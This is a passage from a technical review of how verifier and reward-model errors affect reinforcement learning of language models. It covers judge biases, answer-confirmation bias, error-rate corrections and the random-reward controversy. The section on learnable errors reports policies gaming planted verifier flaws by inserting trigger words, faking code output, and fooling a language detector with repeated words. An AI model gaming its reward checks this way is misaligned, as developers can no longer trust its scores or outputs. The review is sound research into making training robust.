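Omitted steps probably aren't the whole explanation, though, because the same judges overlook gaps elsewhere. The team examined 112 wrong model-written solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average, and 80 of them skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument. They picked these cases because another method had scored them low, so 80 in 112 isn't a general rate, but it does show that a solution with gaps can still score well if it looks finished. The solutions ranked in nearly the same order under two other grading prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt's wording.

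The experts may also have used different methods from the models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) sorted correct solutions to a set of problems by method and found that 31% of the human solutions used a method that no model used. Son and colleagues didn't reword the experts' solutions, so their result could be due to wording, omitted steps, unfamiliar methods or a mix of these.

GRPO compares a policy's rollouts only with each other, so a judge's preference for model-written text over human text would not directly affect the update. But if the judge also scores the policy's terser rollouts too low, the policy would learn to write longer solutions even when the short ones were complete.

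### Verifiers that resemble the solver

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the solutions were from 12 of the 37 models they studied. They turned each solution into a vector with a standard text-embedding model and compared the vectors of different models' solutions to the same problem. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, whether or not the two models came from the same family.

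This looks like a preference for familiar text, which Lu and colleagues compare to people's tendency to trust reasoning like their own. But an embedding reflects a solution's method and final answer as well as its wording. Two similar models may make the same mistakes, so the verifier may accept a wrong solution because it gets the problem wrong in the same way.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) provides a useful control for the related claim that models favour their own answers. Earlier studies counted how often a judge model chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. The paper replaces the judge's wrong answer with one from a third model and repeats the comparison. If the judge chooses the third model's wrong answer just as often, it is bad at judging that question rather than biased towards its own answers.

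Across 16 models and nine datasets, including MATH-500, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of judges' apparent preference for their own answers to uncertainty on hard questions. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% probability of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

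*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tested six verifiers on answers that weren't labelled with the model that wrote them. The verifiers tended to favour their own answers, and did so more strongly when those answers were wrong. A preference for their own phrasing should have helped right and wrong answers about equally, so shared mistakes are the more likely cause of the difference. Shared mistakes may well also explain the results for similar models in Lu and colleagues' study, though neither study tested this explanation on those data.

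### Confirming the answer, then excusing the steps

A verifier can also judge reasoning by whether the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) call this answer confirmation bias. They built 1,001 solutions with right answers but broken reasoning. To break the reasoning, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed information from the question, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

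All nine models solved the original problems at least 94.7% of the time. Yet GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1% and Claude Fable 5, which did best, to 16.6%. When the answer was also wrong, no model gave full marks to more than 2.6% of the solutions.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes excused flawed solutions by filling in missing steps. One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then 25 miles as the distance between the stops, without mentioning the 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1 detected the gap but gave full marks, on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally. In another case, GPT-6 Astra credited a circular solution with an equation that the student had never written.

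To test whether the right answer was causing the leniency, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised the final answer by 1. The verdict changed in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. In most models, the effect was about as large when the team left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer. So the answer clearly influences the verdict. But altering the text also adds a new mistake, because the final answer no longer follows from the last step, and this may explain some of the rejections.

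Some of these solutions may not deserve to lose marks. Many teachers would forgive the missing subtraction in the bike problem, and proof graders that insist on trivial steps wrongly mark down correct proofs. But the grading prompt said that disordered or incomplete reasoning should lose marks, so the models did not follow their instructions. A verifier strict enough to catch every such gap would probably also produce more false negatives.

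The human results suggest a trade-off between catching flawed solutions and accepting sound ones. In the study, 195 American adults graded solutions to school-level problems. They caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, more than most of the models caught on a set that included harder problems. But they also withheld full marks from 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with 3.4% to 9.5% for the models.

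PRMs have the same weakness, although they score each step and don't receive a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 6% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 32% of those with right answers, and it rejected 21% of the sound solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect that Monte Carlo labels, which often mark flawed steps as correct, are part of the cause. They also suggest that PRMs give too little weight to whether a step follows from earlier ones.

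Answer confirmation also counts against correct solutions when the verifier's own answer is wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' study. Having the verifier look for a contradiction instead of solving the problem again may help. *SVSR* (2026), a study of multimodal reasoning, reports that looking for contradictions gave more balanced verdicts, while re-solving was more accurate overall but leaned heavily towards confirming the answer. The researchers alternated between the two methods when preparing their model.

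### Choosing a verifier from another family

Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's usefulness by its gain, its precision minus the share of problems the solver gets right. If the solver gets 50% of the problems right and 71% of the solutions the verifier accepts are correct, the gain is 21 percentage points. Among the strongest models they tested, gains were largest when the solver and verifier came from different families and close to zero when a model checked its own work. Training for reasoning widened this difference, raising the gain across families but making models accept more of their own wrong solutions.

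This strengthens the case for using a verifier from another family, which need not cost more. But the main benefit is fewer false positives, and there is little reason to expect it to fix the other biases in this section. The nine models that Sun and colleagues tested came from four developers, and all of them accepted many more flawed solutions when the final answer was right.

Different model families may also prefer similar writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of a product, research paper or film. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text was only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.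 These are older models, and the task has little to do with mathematics. But if verifiers share this kind of preference when they grade solutions, switching to a verifier from another family would do little to help a solution written in an unusual style.

### Removing presentation from the score

Some reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of internal features. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the weights to make the score depend less on presentation. They collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a bad answer to a good one, and average the difference between the two answers' internal features. Repeating this for several kinds of bad answer gives a set of directions to remove. The new weights are

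$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $w$ is the old list of weights, $P$ picks out the part of it that lies along those directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. If a score were twice the soundness of an answer plus once its polish, and the direction were pure polish, setting $\alpha$ to 1 would leave only the soundness.

The edit needs no retraining, but directions found in practice rarely capture only how a solution is written. Liu and colleagues found theirs using examples from law, policy and compliance. On the mathematics questions in a difficult benchmark, accuracy rose for five of eight reward models and fell for three. One improved from 31% to 53% and another dropped from 36% to 29%, where guessing would give 50%. Before relying on the edit, developers would need to find directions from mathematical examples and check that it didn't lower the scores of correct solutions.

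### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

Son and colleagues propose the more radical step of not grading the solution directly. They show a model the problem and a candidate solution, then ask it to solve a closely related problem whose answer is known. A correct solution should help because its method also applies to the related problem. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed, so if 40 of 64 attempts reach the right answer, it scores 0.625.

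One problem reduces to counting a kind of object, and the correct count is 11,504. A wrong solution reduces the problem correctly but counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A related problem asks for the same count in another algebraic structure, so a model that copies the mistake will probably get that problem wrong too.

This method was much fairer to the experts' solutions, which scored above the average wrong solution 74% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 47% to 67% when the same models acted as judges. A terse solution evidently shows enough of how to solve the problem to be useful, even when a judge model rates it incomplete. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was correct for 76.3% of problems, up from 67.2%.

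The new method loses its advantage on easier problems. On a set of competition questions, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it judged solutions directly and 85.6% with the new method. The score can't separate good solutions from bad ones if the related problem is so easy that the model solves it whatever example it sees, or so hard that it always fails. A correct solution that depends on a trick specific to one problem could also score low, which would be a new kind of false negative.

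Cost is the main obstacle to using this score in training. Son and colleagues found that eight attempts per solution give a fairly stable score. For a run with as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, that would mean about 42 million extra attempts. Every training problem would also need at least one related problem with a reliable answer. The experts received about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. Models can write the variants more cheaply, but a wrong reference answer would penalize solutions that teach the right method. The study used the score only to rank finished solutions, so it's unknown whether a policy trained on it would learn to write helpful hints for related problems instead of solving its own.

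## What do wrong verdicts do to the model being trained?

Under GRPO, one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every rollout in its group. Over a whole training run, the effect of wrong verdicts ranges from a short delay to a policy that can no longer do the task. The severity depends partly on the share of verdicts that are wrong, and much of the remaining variation depends on whether the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers the errors.

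### One rejected answer in a group of eight

Suppose a problem asks which values of k satisfy an inequality, and four of eight rollouts solve it. Three of the four give the answer as k < −5, and the other gives the same set as the interval (−∞, −5). If the checker makes no mistakes, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

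Now suppose the checker can't parse intervals and rejects the fourth solution. The mean drops to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484.

| Rollouts | Advantage, no error | Advantage, one wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, inequality | +1 | (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 |
| One correct, interval | +1 | (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77 |
| Four wrong | −1 | −0.77 |

The four correct solutions still average +0.77, against −0.77 for the wrong ones, so the update favours correct work overall. But the gap between the averages has shrunk from 2 to 1.55. The update also teaches the policy to write inequalities instead of intervals. That change is unrelated to solving the problem, but makes later rejections less likely.

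If only one of eight rollouts solves a harder problem and the checker rejects that rollout, every advantage is zero, as in the earlier group of 16. If the checker also accepts a wrong rollout, the wrong rollout gets the advantage of +2.65 that the correct one should have had.

### Groups that lose their signal

Xu and colleagues measured how often false negatives leave a group with no rollout marked correct. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for about 50% of the problems, while language models grading the same rollouts found none for 35%. So roughly three in ten of the groups that Prime Verifier marked entirely wrong contained a correct solution. The difference narrowed later in training.

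TinyV recovers such solutions, but nearly all of its benefit to one policy came on the benchmark of awkward answers. That policy's average on the other three benchmarks rose only from 49.5 to 49.7, while a second policy improved by 1.6 points on those three. Prime Verifier graded these three benchmarks and may have missed correct answers there too, so the true gain could be larger.

Rollouts in a group answer the same question and often write the answer the same way, so if a checker can't parse one correct answer, it will probably reject the others too. This makes losing a whole group more likely than it would be if the checker's mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes and a 14% chance of rejecting each correct solution, a checker would reject all four correct solutions in a group about once in 2,600 groups.

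Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the checker misjudges all of a group or none of it. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective group size:

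$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Verifier errors cluster, so eight verdicts give less information about those errors than two independent verdicts would. The clustering varied with the form of the answer, from close to zero for answers with units or percent signs to 0.47 for fractions and between 0.66 and 0.69 for intervals and square roots.

Xin warns that some of this correlation could come from shared difficulty, since all eight rollouts are for the same problem. The estimate also uses only rule-based verdicts, not human labels, so it is harder to tell how much of the clustering is verifier error.

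The same paper also makes a simpler comparison, between exact string matching and the most flexible of four rule-based checkers. Switching to the flexible checker reversed the sign of at least one advantage in 0.83% of groups and cut the share of groups with no signal from 67.0% to 64.8%. On these data, the strict checker's main harm was leaving more groups without a signal, and it seldom pushed a solution's probability in the wrong direction.

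### Random errors and the number J

For random errors, a short calculation predicts what training will do. Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Let $f_+$ be the false positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong solution, and $f_-$ the false negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong solution then earns $f_+$ on average, and a correct one earns $1 - f_-$. One formula covers both cases:

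$$\text{expected reward} = f_+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

The expected reward is $f_+$ when $r$ is 0 and $1 - f_-$ when $r$ is 1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $f_+$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. On Cai and colleagues' figures for MATH-500, $J$ is 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the language model.

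Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole run. They show that the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group of eight above, the checker rejected one of four correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.75, and 0.75/0.484 gives the same gap of 1.55. If $p$ is the share of the policy's solutions that are wrong, it changes at the rate

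$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the updates. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. When $J$ is positive, the share of wrong solutions shrinks towards zero, and errors only slow this down. When $J$ is zero, the verifier accepts wrong solutions as often as correct ones, and the policy drifts without improving. When $J$ is negative, the verifier accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones, and training drives accuracy towards zero. The equation also implies that the policy can't learn a problem it never solves, because nothing changes when $p$ is 1.

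Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the verdicts on Python tasks while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But the prediction that noisy training eventually catches up assumes unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi report that with $J$ at 0.3, final scores were 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

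The formula may explain why false positives do more harm here. If only 10% of rollouts are correct, a 60% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate give an advantage gap of 0.62. Swapping the two rates leaves $J$ at 0.3 but raises the gap to 0.89, because fewer wrong solutions earn reward and the rewards vary less. If 90% of rollouts are correct, the original rates give the larger gap. False positives should therefore slow learning more than false negatives do on hard problems, and less on easy ones.

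Many training setups penalize the policy for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Gupta and Joshi note that with this penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so training for longer may not close the gap.

The effect of wrong verdicts also depends on the starting model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

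### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

This theory covers only random errors, but Egashira and colleagues also planted systematic ones. Their problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four rollouts per problem, planting a different error in an otherwise perfect verifier each time. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems in one attempt.

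| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
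| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the format-based false negatives mostly delayed learning, though "delayed" understates the effect in some OLMo runs. After 500 steps, that model was still 13.5 points short with random false negatives and 9 points short with one of the format errors.

The systematic false positives did much more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, nearly every rollout soon passed, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. When it rewarded solutions that opened with "Certainly", the policy began its solutions with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, so accuracy plateaued. The policy's ability was largely intact. At least one of the Qwen policy's 16 attempts was right for 90% of problems, compared with 91% after clean training.

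With "python", the policy inserted the word, but it also wrote code-like text and made up the output without running the code. One solution gave about −33.05 for the sum above, whose value is 79.637. Even with 16 attempts, the Qwen policy solved only 4% of the problems.

The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Suppose two rollouts in a group of four are correct, and the verifier accepts correct rollouts but also any rollout containing a certain phrase. If the phrase appears only in a correct rollout, all four verdicts are right, and the update reinforces both the phrase and sound reasoning. If it appears in a wrong rollout, the verifier accepts three of the four, and the wrong one gets the same advantage of +0.58 as the correct ones. A phrase that usually accompanies bad solutions therefore makes them more common as it spreads.

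Egashira and colleagues measured this with conditional advantage, their term for the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain the phrase. They then trained OLMo separately on each of 51 three-word phrases, and four of those runs showed the pattern.

| Phrase that earns reward | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
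| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompanied good solutions spread, even if they were rare at first, and led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and accompanied bad solutions, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" also accompanied bad solutions but was rarer. Correct solutions without it earned reward too, and the phrase disappeared before it could do damage.

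In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. It made fewer errors at the start than the two-sided version but produced worse policies, probably because it pushed their answers too high or too low.

The same error can also affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the error triggered by that word had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which only stalled the base models, made the instruction-tuned model collapse at almost every tolerance the team tried.

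The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they come from errors planted in simple arithmetic. A real verifier's errors may be harder to find and exploit. Exploitation has also occurred without planted errors, as with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, which came to accept answers with no content. However, the policy trained on the weak MBPP tests did not learn to exploit their false positives, which were not planted either.

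### Escaping a false negative

Systematic false negatives are less dangerous than systematic false positives because every solution that earns reward is still correct. To raise its reward, the policy has to solve the problem and avoid whatever feature causes the verifier to reject correct solutions. With a systematic false positive, the policy can earn reward without solving the problem, just by producing the feature that the verifier wrongly accepts.

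Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct solutions, so $J$ was barely above zero. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, after which its accuracy improved. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both policies had to learn to evade the verifier before they could make much progress on arithmetic, so their improvement was delayed longer than with the format errors.

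One planted error can protect against another. When the verifier rejected responses in English and also rewarded the word "Certainly", with the rejection taking priority, the Qwen policy switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly". Its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

However, if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can't avoid rejection by changing its wording, and it gets no useful signal on those questions.

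### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks. Each time a task came up, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average test reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% the reward dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

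Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update has 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its normal strength and still points in the right direction. $J$ is also 0.6 when both error rates are 20%.

Errors in individual verdicts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they brought the best reward down from 90.0% to about 86%, compared with 89% for reversed groups, though with only two runs per setting for the individual errors. Groups in which every rollout is wrong may explain this. Reversing such a group leaves all rewards equal, so it still has no effect. If each of eight verdicts has a 10% chance of being reversed, the chance that at least one wrong rollout passes is

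$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

and a rollout that passes alone gets an advantage of +2.65.

The setup also partly explains the tolerance for reversed groups. Plesner and colleagues always deducted 0.25 points from responses without a code block and never corrupted this penalty. Some of the improvement under heavy noise may therefore come from the model learning to submit code at all.

Zhu and Kang studied wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. When every reference was wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than the version trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The average gap across the benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

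Unlike reversed groups, these errors don't average out. The fraction problem has 35 wrongly stored as its answer. If the policy often gives 35, the false negative rate on this problem is 100% and the false positive rate is above zero, so $J$ is negative every time the problem comes up. If one problem in ten is like this, $J$ for the whole dataset is still clearly positive, which hides the problems on which training makes the policy less accurate.

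The training records fit this account. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with clean ones, because the policy already tended to give those wrong answers. The policy's output also became less varied. After training on wrong references, it solved fewer problems when allowed several attempts than it had before training. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way, by separating random flips from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. The results also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. With 10% of the data affected, the loss was less than 1 point in one paper and 1.5 points in the other, although the tasks differ. In Zhu and Kang's more practical test, which used the database queries in BIRD, five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when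 trained on the corrected ones.

Plesner and colleagues also have evidence that lasting errors are worse. In two further runs, a language model judged the programs instead of tests. The policy's reward peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores kept rising. A judge's mistakes depend on what it reads, so the same mistake can recur throughout training. The smaller judge clearly wasn't good enough, though these were single runs and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

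### Gains from random rewards

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, Gupta and Joshi report, even though random rewards have a $J$ of zero and a policy should learn nothing from them. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

*Spurious Rewards*, the paper that reported these gains, attributes them to a bias in GRPO. The algorithm limits how much one step can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a cap of 20%, a token can go from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to 1.2%. Even random updates can therefore strengthen habits the policy already has. Qwen2.5-Math models often write Python-like code without running it, a habit associated with better answers on mathematics problems. In Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, a similar habit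 was associated with worse answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the MATH-500 test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvement.

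Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) find both explanations inadequate in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the bias from the cap is too small to teach the policy anything directly, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, which memorized Qwen-Math answers can't explain. They argue that the cap makes the policy's output less random, but find that this alone doesn't guarantee better scores. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought no consistent gain. The studies used different models, prompts and caps, so the cause remains unsettled.

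Before any training, Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model solved 20.6% of the sums at the standard sampling setting and 53.3% at a less random one. An update that only made the model's outputs more predictable could therefore look like a large gain in arithmetic.

This makes it hard to interpret experiments in which a policy improves despite a bad verifier. If a Qwen-Math model gains 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, a similar gain under a noisy verifier doesn't show that the policy learned from the verdicts. Researchers need to compare the noisy run with one that uses random rewards and test on problems newer than the model. They also need to test more than one model family, but Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

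Egashira and colleagues' experiments are the least exposed to this problem of any in this section, because a program generates new sums and the team trained models from two families. Zhu and Kang's mathematics results are more exposed because they come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the researchers included two competitions held after the model's release and a comparison with rewards for format alone. They also removed correct answers hidden among the supposedly wrong labels. Such answers had inflated the gains in earlier work.

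## Can training be made to tolerate a verifier that errs?

Random errors leave the average update pointing the right way but multiply its size by $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to the rewards for GSM8K problems when training two small Qwen models. Sampling more rollouts per problem did not close the resulting gap in accuracy. Extra rollouts reduce the variation around the average update but don't make the average larger. A developer who can't fix the verifier can change how training uses its verdicts.

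### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues assume that a verifier accepts wrong solutions at a fixed rate $f_+$ and rejects correct ones at a fixed rate $f_-$. Their backward correction converts the observed reward $\tilde r$, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{J}$$

Subtracting $f_+$ from the reward makes its average 0 for a wrong solution and $J$ for a correct one. Dividing by $J$ then makes the correct solution's average 1.

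Suppose the verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones, so $J$ is 0.7. An accepted rollout now gets 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.143. The averages are

$$\text{correct: } 0.8 \times 1.286 + 0.2 \times (-0.143) = 1$$
$$\text{wrong: } 0.1 \times 1.286 + 0.9 \times (-0.143) = 0$$

so the estimate is unbiased. But it is right only on average, and a correct rollout that the verifier rejects still gets −0.143. The scatter also grows as $J$ shrinks. With error rates of 40% and 50%, $J$ is 0.1 and the two rewards become +6 and −4. Correct solutions still average 1 and wrong ones 0, but it takes a great many rollouts for the averages to emerge.

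### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Correcting the rewards and then passing them to GRPO changes nothing. In the earlier group of eight, the verifier accepted three rollouts, and each had an advantage of +1.29. With the correction, the mean is 0.393 and the standard deviation 0.692, so the advantage is

$$\frac{1.286 - 0.393}{0.692} \approx 1.29$$

again. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this normalization, as Gupta and Joshi explain.

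El Mansouri and colleagues instead correct the rewards and then change the divisor. One version of their method uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The correction then multiplies every advantage by 1/$J$, or 1.43 in this example. The other version divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be if the verifier made no errors. In the group above, that raises the advantage of an accepted rollout from +1.29 to +1.61. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight rollouts, its advantage rises from +2.65 to +4.85. This larger increase is a drawback because a lone acceptance on a hard problem is unusually likely to be a false positive.

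Neither version changes any verdict. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which also fits the Dr. GRPO version. Larger advantages produce larger updates, which also carry more weight relative to any penalty for drifting from the starting model. The error rates needn't be estimated very accurately, since a poor estimate only changes the multiplier, as long as $J$ is positive and its estimate isn't close to zero.

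### Using only the false negative rate

The forward correction changes the weight that each rollout's verdict gets in the update, and needs only $f_-$. Weights with the required property are $f_-$ for an accepted rollout and $-(1 - f_-)$ for a rejected one. In the example above, these are +0.2 and −0.8, and the average weights are

$$\text{correct: } 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0$$
$$\text{wrong: } 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times (-0.8) = -0.7$$

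On average, the update directly lowers the probabilities of wrong solutions, with strength $J$, and does not directly change those of correct ones. Because the probabilities of all possible solutions add up to 1, the correct ones become more likely. The false positive rate affects the strength of the update but not its direction. The update does not divide by $J$, so the weights stay small even when the verifier is bad. Cai and colleagues report that the forward version learned faster than the backward one and remained stable under heavier noise.

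They estimate the false negative rate, $f_-$, during training by having a small language model recheck some of a rule's rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose the rule accepts 434 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 566, and the model rechecks 57 of the rejections and finds 7 correct. Scaling up to all 566 rejections gives about 70 wrongly rejected solutions. If nearly everything the rule accepted was correct, $f_-$ is 70/(434 + 70), or about 14%.

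The estimate depends on the small model's own errors. The language model that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 accepted a third of the wrong answers. If the small model erred as often, it would judge about 23 of the 57 to be correct, and the estimated rate would be 34%. Using a fallible model this way is still safer than using one in the hybrid verifiers described earlier, because its mistakes change the estimated rate instead of directly rewarding particular wrong solutions.

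### How much the corrections gain

Gupta and Joshi report their largest gain for the forward correction when false negatives were tied to the answer's format. The corrected policy scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues' methods gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule. The theory predicts a small gain when a rule's $J$ is already around 0.9.

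Learned reward models make more errors that need correcting. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of GSM8K, changed numbers in half of its correct answers to make them wrong, and counted how often two reward models misjudged the altered and unaltered answers. They then trained two small policies on the rest of GSM8K with Dr. GRPO.

| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
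| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Another experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues happens to show how much such scores vary by chance. They ran ordinary GRPO on rewards corrected beforehand, which by their proof should match an uncorrected run. With one reward model the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, and with the other it rose from 72.4% to 73.1%. If the correction cancels, the fall of nearly 4 points can only come from chance or some detail of the implementation, though they take it as evidence that the divisor has to change too. Only two of the gains in the table are larger than that fall. Still, every corrected run in the table improved, so the correction probably helps somewhat.

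The Llama policy trained with planted errors and the correction sometimes beat the one trained on perfect verdicts, in one case by 71.0% to 65.7%. The researchers suggest that the correction also prevents overfitting. A simpler possible explanation is that the updates in the run with perfect verdicts were too small. Multiplying that run's advantages by the same 1.43 would test this.

On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

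### Wrong references that match the policy's mistakes

Both corrections assume that a verifier errs at the same rates on every problem. A wrong reference answer breaks this assumption, for example when the stored answer to the fraction problem is 35.

Suppose one problem in ten has a wrong stored answer, as the fraction problem does, the policy gives that answer in 30% of its wrong rollouts, and it is right equally often on every problem. Across the dataset, the false negative rate is 10% and the false positive rate is 3%, so $J$ is 0.87. The backward correction then makes every update about 15% stronger, including the updates that teach the policy to answer 35. The true $J$ for the fraction problem is −0.3, so a correction would have to reverse the update there, but a developer who knew which problems needed this could fix their stored answers instead.

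Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data in which half of the references were the policy's own wrong answers. Even with the true error rates supplied, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. They also tried four other modified algorithms, some of which skip groups with identical rewards or change the limits on each update. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. With the real annotation errors in the BIRD database collection, forward-corrected models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected examples, and one did significantly worse than it did without the correction.

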